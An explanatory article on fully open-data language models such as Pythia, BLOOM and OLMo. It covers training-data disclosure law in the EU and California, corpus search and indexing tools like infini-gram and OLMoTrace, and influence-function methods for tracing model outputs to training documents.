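# Fully open-data language models: what access to the training data reveals about behaviour

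## What is a fully open-data model, and what do ordinary disclosures say?

A fully open-data language model is one whose developers have published both the model and the text it was trained on. Few developers do this. The companies behind the best-known chat assistants publish neither, and many others release the model but not the text. Fully open-data models come mostly from non-profit institutes, universities and research collectives. The best known are Pythia, BLOOM and OLMo.

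Anyone with enough storage can compare a fully open-data model's behaviour with its training data. Researchers have used this to test whether the data predicts the behaviour: which facts the model will know, which passages it will repeat word for word, how far its test scores can be trusted, and whether it will produce unwanted output. The European Union has required developers to publish a description of their training data since 2025, and California has since 2026, but a description provides much less information than the data itself.

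### How a model learns from text

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. The text that developers train it on is its corpus. The model's parameters, also called weights, are the adjustable numbers inside it, and they start out random. The training program feeds in a batch of text, compares the model's probabilities with the tokens that actually came next, and shifts every parameter slightly to make those tokens more probable. It then repeats the process with the next batch.

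In symbols, training on a text of T tokens x₁, …, x_T lowers the average loss

L = −(1/T) Σ log p(x_t | x₁, …, x_{t−1}),

where p is the probability that the model gave to each token in view of the tokens before it. This formula is the first reason to expect that a corpus foretells behaviour. Suppose the words "the capital of Kazakhstan is" occur 100 times in a corpus, followed 90 times by "Astana" and ten times by "Nur-Sultan", the city's official name from 2019 to 2022, and suppose nothing earlier in the text tells the cases apart. A model that gave each name a probability of one half would have an average loss of 0.69 at that point. The lowest loss anyone can reach there is about 0.33, and a model reaches it by giving the two names 0.9 and 0.1, which are their shares in the corpus. So someone who had counted the phrases could have predicted the model's answer without running the model.

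The simple counting argument is harder to apply in most cases, because much of what people type into a model does not appear in its corpus. The model then has to generalise from text that resembles the prompt in ways nobody has fully specified. Small models also lack room for rare facts, even when the corpus records them accurately. Experiments are needed to show how far the argument still holds.

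The training data also comes in several parts, because developers usually train in stages. Pretraining uses nearly all of the text, often trillions of tokens of web pages, books, code and papers. Mid-training uses a smaller, selected mix, typically richer in mathematics, code and worked questions. The result is a base model, which continues text but does not reliably answer requests. Post-training turns it into an assistant, using examples of good answers, pairs of answers with the better one marked, and tasks with a reward for success. In the reward-based part, the model learns from answers it generates during the run, so a published dataset of tasks and scoring rules may not include the answers the model learned from.

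Training runs last weeks or months, and developers save copies of the model, called checkpoints, along the way. By comparing checkpoints, a researcher can see roughly when during training the model learned a fact or a habit.

### The models and their corpora

A closed model runs only on its developer's machines, and outsiders use it through a website or a paid service. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the parameters, so anyone can run and modify it, but keeps the training data private. Meta's Llama models and those of the Chinese company DeepSeek are open-weight. The weights alone can reveal very little about the data. Thinking Machines Lab, a US company, released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion parameters trained on 45 trillion tokens. In *Inkling*, Willison found "almost nothing of interest" in the model's training-data documentation.

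The fully open-data models are smaller and fewer. These families have carried most of the research:

| Model | Developer and date | Parameters | Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Neo | EleutherAI, 2021 | up to 2.7 billion | the Pile: 825 GiB, mostly English, from 22 sources |
| BLOOM | BigScience, 2022 | up to 176 billion | ROOTS: 1.6 terabytes, 46 natural and 13 programming languages |
| Pythia | EleutherAI, 2023 | 70 million to 12 billion | the Pile |
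| OLMo | Allen Institute for AI, 2024 | 1 and 7 billion | Dolma: about 3 trillion tokens |
| SmolLM | Hugging Face, 2024 | 135 million to 1.7 billion | a selection from FineWeb, with synthetic textbooks and code |
| Apertus | Swiss universities and their supercomputing centre, 2025 | 8 and 70 billion | about 15 trillion tokens, many from FineWeb and its multilingual successor |
| Olmo 3 | Allen Institute for AI, 2025 | 7 and 32 billion | Dolma 3: a 5.9-trillion-token training mix |

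EleutherAI, which began as a volunteer collective, designed Pythia for studying training, and it has the cleanest training record of any family in the table. The suite has 16 models in eight sizes, with two versions of each size, one trained on the Pile and one on a copy of the Pile with duplicate documents removed. All models that share a version of the Pile were trained on the same text in the same order. The team kept 154 checkpoints of each model: one from before training, ten from steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one from every thousandth step up to 143,000. Each step covers about two million tokens. A researcher can therefore find when a passage appeared in training and compare the model shortly before and after it, at all eight sizes.

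The Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit in Seattle, has kept its Olmo series closer to current practice, and its releases include mid-training and post-training data as well as the pretraining corpus. The word "corpus" can easily mislead, however. Olmo 3's corpus, Dolma 3, is a pool of about 9.3 trillion tokens, from which the developers drew the 5.9-trillion-token mix for pretraining. Predictions about the model's behaviour should use the mix, because a passage in the pool may never have reached the model, and a mix can also repeat some documents and reduce the share of others.

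FineWeb is a dataset rather than a model. Hugging Face, which hosts much of the world's open machine-learning material, made it in 2024 by filtering Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. *What Carries Forward?* (Islam and Zaman, 2026) covers model reports found up to 29 August 2026, and the latest Olmo model it includes is Olmo 3. It also includes open releases that appear less often in research on data and behaviour, among them Marin, K2, Amber and MAP-Neo.

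"Fully open" needs qualifying for several of these. BigScience, the international collaboration behind BLOOM, put much of ROOTS behind access requests and requires users to accept its ethical charter. It gave the public a search tool. Later versions of the Pile lack Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books that its host took down in 2023 after a complaint from a Danish anti-piracy group. A researcher who searches one of these versions for a passage and finds no match can't tell whether Pythia was trained on that passage in Books3.

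Tülu 3 (2024), also from the Allen Institute, is only partly open. The institute published all the post-training data but built the model on Meta's Llama 3.1, whose pretraining data remains undisclosed. Researchers can study what the post-training examples changed in Tülu 3, but they cannot trace the rest of its behaviour to its training data.

### What the law requires developers to disclose

Between silence and a complete corpus lie several intermediate degrees of disclosure. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, sort them by what the developer hands over:

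- **Dataset information:** documents about the data itself, such as its size, its sources, how the developer processed it, and whether it contains personal information or copyrighted works.
- **Supply-chain information:** documents about where the data came from, including who collected it, under what licence and consent, and through which vendors and paid workers.
- **Membership access:** an outsider submits a document and learns whether the corpus contains it.
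- **Subset access:** the developer hands over samples or some of the datasets.
- **Full access:** the developer hands over everything used in one or more stages of training.

The documents are a coarse disclosure because they describe the training text without including any of it. Membership access is the simplest form of query access, and other forms can also return counts.

Shen and colleagues match each aim of transparency with the least disclosure that would serve it. A summary is enough for a consumer who wants to avoid products that use personal data. People need membership access to check whether a model was trained on their own data or whether test questions were in the corpus. An auditor needs a large random sample or the whole corpus to judge whether the data represents a population. They found that no policy in force mandated membership access. They also caution that even full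 access has limits, because a representative corpus is neither necessary nor sufficient for an unbiased model. A developer can give some examples extra weight or change the training method.

Article 53(1)(d) of the EU's AI Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model, including open-source ones, to publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of its training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form of that summary, which covers every stage from pretraining to post-training. California's AB 2013 took effect on 1 January 2026 and applies to generative systems released since the start of 2022. AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)* (2024) reproduces the text, which lists twelve topics that a developer's "high-level summary" must cover. For someone who wants to predict behaviour, the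 two rules compare as follows.

| Property of the data | EU template | California AB 2013 |
|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | one of three bands: under 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, over 10 trillion | number of data points, in general ranges if the developer prefers |
| Sources | names of large public datasets, with links; top 10% of domains in the provider's own crawl; for licensed data, only that it exists and its type | sources or owners of the datasets |
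| Exact share of each source | no requirement | no express requirement |
| Languages | a general description | no express requirement |
| Dates | month of the latest data; period of crawling | period of collection; date of first use |
| Filtering | steps to respect copyright opt-outs and remove illegal content | whether the developer cleaned or changed the data, and why |
| Machine-generated text | whether the provider used it, and which models produced it | whether the developer used it |
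| Presence of a particular document | no requirement | no express requirement |

The size bands are very wide. Pythia's training runs covered about 300 billion tokens and Olmo 3's pretraining mix has 5.9 trillion, nearly twenty times as many, yet both fall in the middle band. The EU's section on illegal content also leaves out data selection meant to raise a model's capability, which anyone forecasting capability would want to know about.

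The list of domains is more informative, and FineWeb, which draws on 4 million domains, gives some idea how much. According to Hugging Face's *EU Training Data Transparency*, the top 1,000 domains hold 13% of its pages and the top 10,000 hold 28%. If a large company had made such a crawl itself, its list would name about 400,000 domains and cover well over 28% of the pages. A small company may list only 5% of its domains or 1,000, whichever is lower, so its list would cover about 13%. (These figures are approximate because the template ranks domains by amount of content, while Hugging Face counted pages.) Neither list would show how much text came from each domain. The closest the template comes to query access is the Commission's recommendation, which isn't binding, that providers tell rightsholders on request whether they scraped domains that aren't on the list.

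A summary can lead readers to the text itself through the public datasets it lists. A provider must name and link any public dataset that makes up more than 3% of the public data it used for a given medium. If FineWeb is on the list, anyone can download it, but they still won't know how much of it the provider used, because the template requires only a general description of how the provider chose parts of it.

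Compliance has been uneven. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for European summaries published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026. By the end of that month it had sent formal requests to more than 30 companies without a published summary, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. In California, OpenAI and Anthropic posted their disclosures, while xAI challenged the law in court, according to Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator*. A federal judge refused on 5 March 2026 to suspend the law for xAI. The company appealed, and Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, reported no ruling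 as of 28 November.

### What developers disclose in practice

The audit by Islam and Zaman measures how much developers disclose, regardless of what the law requires. They checked 41 model releases from 17 families against 24 criteria from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard that Stanford researchers maintain. The criteria cover only pretraining, including how the developer acquired and processed the data, what the corpus contains, and how much computing the run took. A release earns a point for each criterion that its official documents satisfy in full.

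The 14 releases classed as open-source or reproducible scored between 14 (BLOOM) and 18 (Cerebras-GPT, another family trained on the Pile). Pythia and Olmo 3 scored 17. The 27 open-weight releases scored between 1 and 10. Islam and Zaman point out that part of this gap results from their method, because they used the availability of data and code both to classify the releases and to score them.

Of the 27 open-weight releases, 23 gave the size of the corpus, two gave an adequate breakdown by language, and none gave one by domain. A reader who wants to infer behaviour from the training documents therefore usually gets only the corpus size, which is the least informative figure about their content. Surprisingly, none of the 14 fully open releases met the criterion for language composition and only three met the one for domain composition, though all 14 had made their data replicable. Anyone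 with the corpus can work out these breakdowns, given time and computing power, but the developer's account may not include them even for an open model.

Documentation also does not reliably improve from one release to the next. In 24 comparisons of consecutive releases in the same model family, the documentation score fell 11 times and rose six times. The report on Meta's first Llama listed its data sources and their sampling proportions, but the reports on Llama 2 and Llama 3.1 have no equivalent list. DeepSeek's score fell from 6 for its early models to 3 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

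The scores are somewhat rough. A language model did the first round of coding, then one author and after that the other checked every entry, so there is no independent measure of agreement between readers. The criteria are also strict. None of the 41 releases earned the point for external access to data, even though anyone can download the corpora of some of these models. A zero therefore means that the documents did not meet the criterion as worded, and the information may well exist elsewhere.

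### Prediction and later explanation

Access to the training corpus makes it easy to find an explanation for a model's output, but it is much harder to tell whether the explanation is good. Suppose a model makes a strange claim, and a researcher searches six trillion tokens and finds pages that make the same claim. Those pages don't show that the data predicted the output, because a corpus of that size contains many strange claims and the model repeats only some of them. If the researcher can find a supporting page for 95% of the odd claims the model makes, and also for 90% of comparable claims it never makes, then finding a page is of almost no use in predicting what the model will do. A researcher who searches only for claims the model has made will never discover the second figure.

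To make a prediction, the researcher starts with a property of the data and a rule that connects it with behaviour, works out what the rule implies, and only then looks at what the model does. In the strictest form, the researcher changes the corpus, writes down the expected effect and then trains a new model. This counterfactual retraining also tests whether the data caused the behaviour. It is expensive, and researchers have mostly done it with small models or short additional training runs.

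Much of the work on open-data models falls in between. The researchers studied a finished model, but they derived their rule from some of the questions, checkpoints or model sizes and tested it on others they had set aside. This is a fair test if they did not adjust the rule after seeing the results. A correlation computed once, over all the data, on a model whose behaviour was already known is weaker evidence, even if the researchers call it a prediction.

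Researchers who claim that training data predicts behaviour should specify which behaviour, because success with facts about famous people implies little about insults or test scores. They should also specify which property of the data they used, such as a count of documents, an exact match, the proportion of some kind of text or just the date of collection. They should state whether they fixed the prediction before or after they saw the behaviour, and report how accurate it was compared with a prediction from information that is easier to get. For example, a one-line description of the corpus is enough to predict that a model trained almost wholly on English will do badly in Swahili, but someone would probably have to look at the text to predict which of two Swahili questions the model will get right.

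## How can anyone search trillions of tokens, and what does a match prove?

The Allen Institute trained its OLMo 2 models, the predecessors of Olmo 3, on about 4.6 trillion tokens, or roughly 18 terabytes of text. A program reading one gigabyte per second would take five hours to search all of it for a single sentence. Researchers want to check thousands of sentences, so every practical tool builds an index in advance. An index is a rearranged copy or digest of the corpus that lets a program go almost directly to the right place.

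### Keyword ranking and exact search

BigScience released a public search tool for ROOTS, the corpus used to train BLOOM, that offers two kinds of search. For one of them, Piktus, Akiki and colleagues (2023), in *The ROOTS Search Tool*, split the corpus into 2.2 billion snippets of at most 128 words and built inverted indexes, which list the snippets that contain each word. The tool looks up the words in a query and scores the matching snippets with BM25, a standard formula in search engines. Each query word that a snippet contains raises its score. Rare words add more than common ones, so "Kazakhstan" counts for more than "capital". Each repetition of a word adds less than the one before, and long snippets score slightly lower because they contain more words of every kind. BM25 ignores word order, so it can find a fact in a sentence built quite differently from the query if the words are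 the same, but it misses a paraphrase that shares none of them.

Putting the query in quotation marks runs an exact search instead, which returns every document containing that string, with matching capitals and punctuation. In both modes the tool shows only short snippets, so that nobody can reconstruct the whole corpus from the results.

Piktus and colleagues found Danish and Ukrainian text in BLOOM's training corpus, although neither language is among the 46 on the corpus's official list. Someone who relied on the list would have been surprised to see BLOOM produce a Danish sentence.

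### Auditing a whole corpus

Researchers can search a corpus for something they already have in mind, but counting everything in it helps them discover what else is there. *What's In My Big Data?* (WIMBD; Elazar, Bhagia and colleagues, 2023) presents tools for both. The search tools use Elasticsearch, a widely used search engine with an inverted index. The counting tools divide a corpus among many processors, tally each part separately, and add up the tallies.

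Counting is easy for properties with a limited number of values, such as document length, but a large corpus contains too many different 10-grams (runs of ten tokens) to keep in memory. WIMBD therefore puts each 10-gram through a hash function, which turns any text into a number of fixed size, and counts those numbers. Different 10-grams occasionally get the same number, which makes their counts too high. WIMBD also uses hashes to find duplicate documents, by looking for ones that match.

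The team ran sixteen analyses on ten corpora, including the Pile, C4 (a cleaned web crawl from Google researchers) and RedPajama (an open imitation of the training data for Meta's first Llama). Several of the findings had not been documented before. About half of RedPajama's documents are duplicates. In OSCAR, a web corpus related to part of ROOTS, one notice telling visitors to register before logging in appears 1.8 million times. More than 60% of the Pile's documents are also duplicates, but this was already known because EleutherAI had deliberately included some sources more than once.

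The distribution of document lengths should form a smooth curve, and a spike usually means that a machine produced the text or cut it off. Nearly 1% of the documents in the Pile are exactly 8,194 characters long because they come from a set of mathematics exercises truncated at that length. Spikes in C4's curve revealed thousands of near-copies, such as pages from a telephone directory site that differ only in the phone number, even though C4's makers had removed exact duplicates. The most common 10-gram in the Pile is a row of ten dashes, and a row of ten question marks occurs nine million times in C4.

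The audit also found large amounts of personal data. Elazar and colleagues estimate that the Pile contains 19.8 million email addresses and 38 million phone numbers, but their search patterns were crude. When they checked 100 of the Pile's supposed email addresses by hand, only 43 were real. They estimate that mC4-en, the English part of a larger Google crawl, contains 201 million email addresses, and 92 of the 100 they checked there were real. Estimates of toxic language varied with the detector. An automatic classifier flagged between 1% and 16.5% of documents, depending on the corpus, while a list of terms flagged between 0.01% and 16.6%. WIMBD also found test questions, which can affect benchmark scores.

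These findings don't link the text to a model's behaviour, but they affect any attempt to do so. If half the documents in a corpus are copies, a researcher counting how often it mentions a person has to decide whether to include the copies. The findings can also change the corpus. Dolma's developers used WIMBD's results while assembling it and found bugs in their deduplication program.

### The suffix array

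Researchers checking whether a model has copied text need to look up exact phrases of any length. Storing a count for every phrase is impractical. For a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens, a table of the 5-grams alone would fill 28 terabytes, and the tables grow very quickly as phrases get longer. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) avoids these tables by using a suffix array.

It can be worked by hand on the text "to be or not to be". Number the words from 1 to 6. A suffix is everything from a given word to the end, so the text has six suffixes, and in alphabetical order they are:

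| Row | Suffix | Starts at word | Word just before it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | be | 6 | to |
| 2 | be or not to be | 2 | to |
| 3 | not to be | 4 | or |
| 4 | or not to be | 3 | be |
| 5 | to be | 5 | not |
| 6 | to be or not to be | 1 | (none) |

The suffix array is just the third column: 6, 2, 4, 3, 5, 1. The computer doesn't store the suffixes, because it can read each one from its starting point in the text. To count "to be", it looks for suffixes that begin with those words. These are always next to one another because the suffixes are in alphabetical order. Here they are in rows 5 and 6, so the phrase occurs twice, at words 5 and 1.

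To find the first and last of these rows, the program checks whether the phrase belongs before or after the middle of the list, then repeats the check on the half that remains. Doubling the text adds one step, so searching a trillion tokens takes about 40 steps, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly a trillion.

Infini-gram stores each token in two bytes and the position where its suffix starts in another five. The index for RedPajama's 1.4 trillion tokens took one machine two days to build and filled ten terabytes of disk. Infini-gram can count how often a phrase occurs in less than 20 milliseconds on average, however long or common the phrase is. Liu and colleagues also indexed Dolma, the Pile and C4, bringing the total to five trillion tokens.

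They then used the index to predict text. They took documents that were not in the Pile and removed from the Pile anything that overlapped heavily with them. At each position in a document, the program found the longest run of preceding tokens that occurs in the Pile and checked which tokens followed it there. At 47% of positions, the token the human author had written followed the run in more than half of its occurrences. When the run was at least 15 tokens long, the figure rose above 75%. This applies the counting argument from the Kazakhstan example to a whole corpus, though here it predicts what people wrote, not what a model will write.

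### Smaller indexes, and sketches that only confirm presence

An index that uses seven bytes per token takes up more space than the text. In *Infini-gram mini*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025) reduced the index to 44% of the corpus's size with the FM-index, a structure that biologists use to search genomes.

The FM-index relies on the last column of the table above: to, to, or, be, not, and a blank. Suffixes that begin alike tend to follow the same word, so in a long text this column is full of repetitions, and a computer can compress it well. It also allows counting, by working through a phrase backwards. To count "not to be", start with the suffixes that begin with "be", in rows 1 and 2. The word before both is "to", so "to be" occurs twice. Those two occurrences are rows 5 and 6, where the preceding words are "not" and nothing. So "not to be" occurs once. By stepping backwards in this way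 the program can also rebuild the original text, which it therefore doesn't need to keep. (The real index uses bytes instead of words and stores only every 32nd starting point.)

Xu and colleagues indexed 46 terabytes, including the Pile and three snapshots of Common Crawl from early 2025, in 50 days on a single machine. Compressing the index makes searches slower. Counting the occurrences of a string takes up to 0.4 seconds if it is short and up to 25 seconds if it has 1,000 characters.

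An index can shrink much further if it only has to check whether a passage is present. Marone and Van Durme (2023), in *Data Portraits*, recorded the whole Pile in 27 gigabytes, about 3% of its size, with a Bloom filter, which is a long row of bits that all start at zero. The program cuts the corpus into pieces of 50 characters, runs each piece through several hash functions, and sets the bits at the resulting positions to one. To look up a new piece, it computes that piece's positions in the same way and checks the bits there. If any bit is zero, the piece was never stored, and if all are one, it probably was, though other pieces may together have set the same bits.

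With the best choice of hash functions, the probability of such a false alarm is about 0.62ᵇ, where b is the number of bits per piece. Marone and Van Durme used about 14 bits, which gives a probability of roughly one in 800. They tested the filter on *New York Times* articles from August 2023, which are too recent to be in the Pile, and measured a false-alarm rate of about one in 1,400.

The corpus is cut into 50-character pieces at fixed points, so the filter can miss a passage that straddles a cut. Only a string of 99 characters or more is certain to contain a complete piece. The filter also cannot show where a passage came from or how often it occurs. Its great advantage is secrecy, because an outsider would have to guess 50 characters correctly at a time to reconstruct a document. The maker of a closed model could therefore publish a filter of its corpus without releasing the text, as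 *Data Portraits* proposed. *StarCoder* (2023), the report on an open code-writing model, describes a similar filter in use. A plug-in checks the model's output against a 26-gigabyte filter built from the training code, and programmers who get a match can look it up in a full index.

| Tool | Corpora | What a query returns | Size of the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROOTS Search Tool | ROOTS | snippets ranked by shared words, or exact matches | 1.6 times the text, for the ranked search |
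| WIMBD | ten, including the Pile | documents and counts | about twice the text |
| Infini-gram | Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile, C4 | exact counts and documents | 7 bytes per token |
| Infini-gram mini | the Pile, DCLM-baseline, Common Crawl snapshots | exact counts and documents, more slowly | 0.44 times the text |
| Data Portraits | the Pile, the Stack (code) | "probably present" or "not stored" | 0.03 times the text |

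### OLMoTrace

With all these tools, someone has to decide what to search for. A model's answer may contain hundreds of phrases, and most people would not know which to try. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) automates that choice on the Allen Institute's public chat page. After an OLMo model answers a question, the user can press a button to highlight parts of the answer and see training documents that contain the same words. For the 32-billion-parameter OLMo 2 assistant, the system searches 3.2 billion documents and 4.6 trillion tokens, covering pretraining, mid-training and post-training.

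1. **Find the longest matches.** The program looks for every stretch of the answer that occurs word for word in the training data. A stretch may not run past the end of a sentence or line, and may not begin or end inside a word. If one match lies inside a longer one, only the longer one stays.
2. **Keep the unusual ones.** It multiplies together the frequencies of the tokens in each match, and keeps the matches with the lowest products, one for every 20 tokens of the answer. This favours long phrases with rare words. Liu and colleagues had first kept simply the longest phrases, but the documents they led to were less relevant.
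3. **Fetch documents.** For each remaining match it retrieves up to ten documents, chosen at random if there are more.
4. **Merge.** Overlapping matches become one highlight, and passages from the same document become one entry.
5. **Rank.** BM25 compares each document with the user's question and the whole answer, and the documents that share most of their important words come first.

An answer of 450 tokens contains about 100,000 stretches, so the first step would be by far the slowest if the program had to try each one separately. Instead, it uses the alphabetical order of the suffix array to find the longest match starting at a given token with a single lookup. Suppose the answer contains "to be happy", and the corpus is again "to be or not to be". The program searches for the whole phrase and doesn't find it, but the search ends where the phrase would belong in the list, between row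 5 ("to be") and row 6 ("to be or not to be"). Because the list is alphabetical, one of these two neighbours must share the longest opening with the phrase. The program compares the phrase with both and finds that the longest match is "to be", without having to look up "to", "to be" and "to be happy" in turn. It starts one such lookup at every token of the answer and runs them all at the same time.

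Liu and colleagues timed the system on 98 conversations whose answers averaged 458 tokens. The first three steps, which do most of the computation, took 4.46 seconds per answer.

The team also had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rate each document's relevance to the conversation from 0 to 3, where 2 means the right topic in a slightly different context. The top-ranked document in each list averaged 1.82, and the top five averaged 1.50. About 63% of the top-ranked documents scored at least 2. For an earlier version of the system, a human expert gave the top-ranked documents an average of 1.90, compared with 1.73 from GPT-4o, and the two sets of ratings agreed fairly well. However, the team used GPT-4o's scores to choose the final settings, so 1.82 is probably a little high. The scores also measure only a document's relevance, not whether the model learned anything from it.

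### What a match proves

If the index covers the text the model was actually trained on, an exact match proves that the words were in that text. What else it proves depends first on its length, because short phrases recur in ordinary language. In the infini-gram experiment, a typical token in a new human-written document followed a run of six tokens that already occurred somewhere in the Pile, though nobody had copied anything. We should therefore expect six-token matches in any fluent writing, including a model's answers.

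Longer matches are better evidence, though coincidences still occur. Marone and Van Durme found that in a large part of the Pile, 79% of 10-character strings occur more than once, against 7.5% of 25-character strings and 1.6% of 50-character strings. When they tested new *New York Times* text, one genuine 50-character match was little more than the name "National Counterintelligence and Security Center". They never found two adjacent 50-character strings that both matched, so a matching passage of 100 characters or more is a much safer sign of common origin.

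Even a long match does not show what the model learned from the text. Piktus and colleagues asked BLOOM to complete two passages from Shakespeare. It continued "To be or not to be" correctly, and they found at least 47 sources for that speech in ROOTS, its training corpus. It failed on a less famous passage from *Macbeth*, even though they found at least seven sources for it there.

A match can also be about the wrong person or event. ROOTS contains 231 references to the death of Queen Elizabeth, but they all concern Elizabeth I, who died in 1603, so they are not evidence that BLOOM can answer questions about the death of Elizabeth II in September 2022.

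A search that finds no match is also informative. When asked when the Golden Gate Bridge was transported across Egypt for the second time, BLOOM replied that the first time was in the late 19th century, when the bridge went from San Francisco to Cairo. The researchers searched ROOTS, its training corpus, and found neither this claim nor any mention of anything else going from San Francisco to Cairo. That rules out copying, but it doesn't explain why the model accepted the false premise. Someone with only the corpus also wouldn't have known what phrase to search for.

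Liu and colleagues warn in *OLMoTrace* that the retrieved documents are neither proof of a causal effect on the answer nor evidence that the answer is right. The Allen Institute made a bolder claim when it announced Olmo 3, promising that OLMoTrace would let users see "not only what the model is doing, but why".

Willison (2025), a software developer and blogger, tested OLMoTrace in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM* by asking the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 for a conference biography of himself. The model generated a biography in which he had co-founded a company called co:here and worked at Anthropic, both of which are false. OLMoTrace did not explain these errors, since the documents it retrieved had nothing to do with him. One shared the words "societal implications of technology, emphasizing the" with the answer, and another, about a different man, shared "is a software engineer and entrepreneur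 based in".

This is a single case, but it follows from how the tool works. The false claims needed explaining, and a model can assemble a false claim from many documents about other people, none of which contains the sentence itself. A search for identical wording then finds only the stock phrases around the claim. The announcement therefore overstated what exact matching can do.

Even an exact match does not prove that the model recalled the text from its training data. When an OLMo model solved a problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, OLMoTrace showed that one step, the calculation that there are 210 ways to choose four things out of ten, occurs word for word in the post-training data. The model may have recalled that line, or it may have done the calculation itself and written it in the usual notation. To find out which, one would have to test the model on similar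 calculations that are not in the data.

### Estimating what a document did to the model

Retraining the model without a document would directly test that document's effect, but doing this for every document would take too much compute. Influence functions, a statistical method that Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang applied to neural networks in 2017, estimate that effect without retraining.

The estimate uses the gradient of the loss. For any piece of text, the gradient is a list with one number per parameter, showing how the loss on that text would change if the parameter rose slightly. Suppose that training has found the parameters with the lowest average loss over N documents. Taking out document z moves that lowest point a little, and so changes the loss on a test answer q by approximately

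ΔL(q) ≈ (1/N) · ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the gradients for the answer and the document. H, the Hessian, is a matrix that describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, and so how far the parameters would move. A large positive value means that the answer would become less probable without the document. Roughly speaking, a document has influence if training on it pushes the parameters in the same direction as training on the answer would.

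This method is hard to apply to language models. Their training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum. H has a row and a column for each of several billion parameters, so it has to be approximated crudely. The method also requires computing and storing a gradient for every document.

In *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) used gradients to estimate which passages in an entire pretraining corpus influenced a model's outputs. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, which contained 160 billion tokens in 365 million passages. Their method, TrackStar, compresses each gradient to about 65,000 numbers, scales it so that long documents don't dominate, and gives less weight to features that all the test questions share. The stored gradients filled 87 terabytes. At the same rate, Olmo 3's 5.9-trillion-token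 mix would need about 3,200 terabytes, which helps explain why OLMoTrace matches words instead.

The team took 5,415 facts, such as which country a college is in, and retrieved the ten top-ranked passages for each fact with TrackStar and again with BM25. They then checked whether the passages stated the fact and whether they affected the model. To measure the effect, they gave the finished model one extra training step on a passage and measured how much the probability of the correct answer rose.

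| Passages retrieved from C4 | Facts with a passage stating them in the top ten | Average rise in the probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| by BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 percentage points |
| by TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 percentage points |

BM25, which does not use the model, was much better at finding text that states the fact, but TrackStar's passages had more than twice the effect. In a separate run with sentences from Wikipedia, sentences already known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, while those TrackStar chose raised it by 0.90.

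The passages give some idea why. The model correctly answered that a man named Alemayehu Shumye died in Addis Ababa, but the most influential passage was about a different Alemayehu, a professor in California. The model may well have learned nothing about Shumye and picked an Ethiopian city because his name is Ethiopian. When the model had to give a Dutchman's native language, the top passage mentioned only that he was born in Amsterdam. Some results were noise. The top passage for the fact that Cadillac began in Detroit was an advertisement for a podcast about comics.

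A document that states a fact is not necessarily what led the model to its answer. Chang and colleagues found that the gap between the documents that state a fact and those that influence the answer narrowed as models grew larger and trained longer, which suggests that better models rely more on text that states the fact. The gap was still wide at 8 billion parameters.

The comparison favours TrackStar, though, because the test is close to the method's own definition of influence. TrackStar selects passages whose gradients point the same way as the answer's, and the test's extra training step moves the parameters along the passage's gradient. The test also measures the effect of training a finished model on a passage once more, while the interesting question is usually what would have happened if the model had never been trained on it. These effects can differ greatly. If a model learned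 a common fact early on, training on it again changes almost nothing, so the documents that taught it the fact may get low scores. Researchers could use checkpoints like Pythia's to compute influence at the time of learning.

Later work strengthens the case for caution. *Under the Influence* (2026) tested whether influence functions find training examples that have the property under study, or ones that only share something else with the test question. The top-ranked examples were relevant on average but often lacked the property, and the results varied with the property, the model size and the version of the method. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) notes that BM25 beats gradient methods on some benchmarks and loses on others. Its own benchmark uses invented facts, which a model could have learned only from the documents that state them. This removes the doubt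 about the true source that is present in every experiment with real facts.

The most damaging evidence against influence estimates comes from experiments that changed the data. *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which the estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers deleted examples or gave them more weight, which limits their use for predicting the effects of such changes.

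*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) argues that attribution is mainly useful for explanation, and that the examples that most influenced a model are not necessarily the ones to train it on next.

### Ranking the evidence

Suppose a model answers that Seattle's Space Needle was built for the World's Fair of 1962, and a researcher thinks that it learned this from certain web pages. There are four kinds of evidence for such a claim, from weakest to strongest:

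| Evidence | What the researcher does | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Match | finds pages in the corpus with the same words | the model may have learned it elsewhere, or would have guessed it anyway |
| Correlation | compares many landmarks, and finds that the model does better on those with more pages | famous landmarks may be easier for some other reason |
| Influence estimate | calculates how the answer would change without the pages | the approximation may be poor |
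| Counterfactual retraining | removes the pages, trains again and asks again | the result may hold only for that model and that way of training |

Correlation ranks above a match because it also includes the landmarks the model gets wrong and the pages it learned nothing from. An influence estimate ranks above correlation because it concerns these particular pages and this model. Its ranking is the least certain of the four, and an estimate that nobody has checked by actually removing pages may deserve less trust than a careful correlation over thousands of cases.

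Retraining is the standard for judging the other methods, but it needs care too. If a hundred pages give the date of the Space Needle, removing one will change nothing, but that doesn't show that the pages had no effect. The researcher has to remove all of them, including paraphrases that an exact search won't find. Training also involves chance because the parameters start out random, so two models trained on identical data can answer a hard question differently. If a researcher compares only one model trained with the pages and one trained without them, any difference may be due only to chance.

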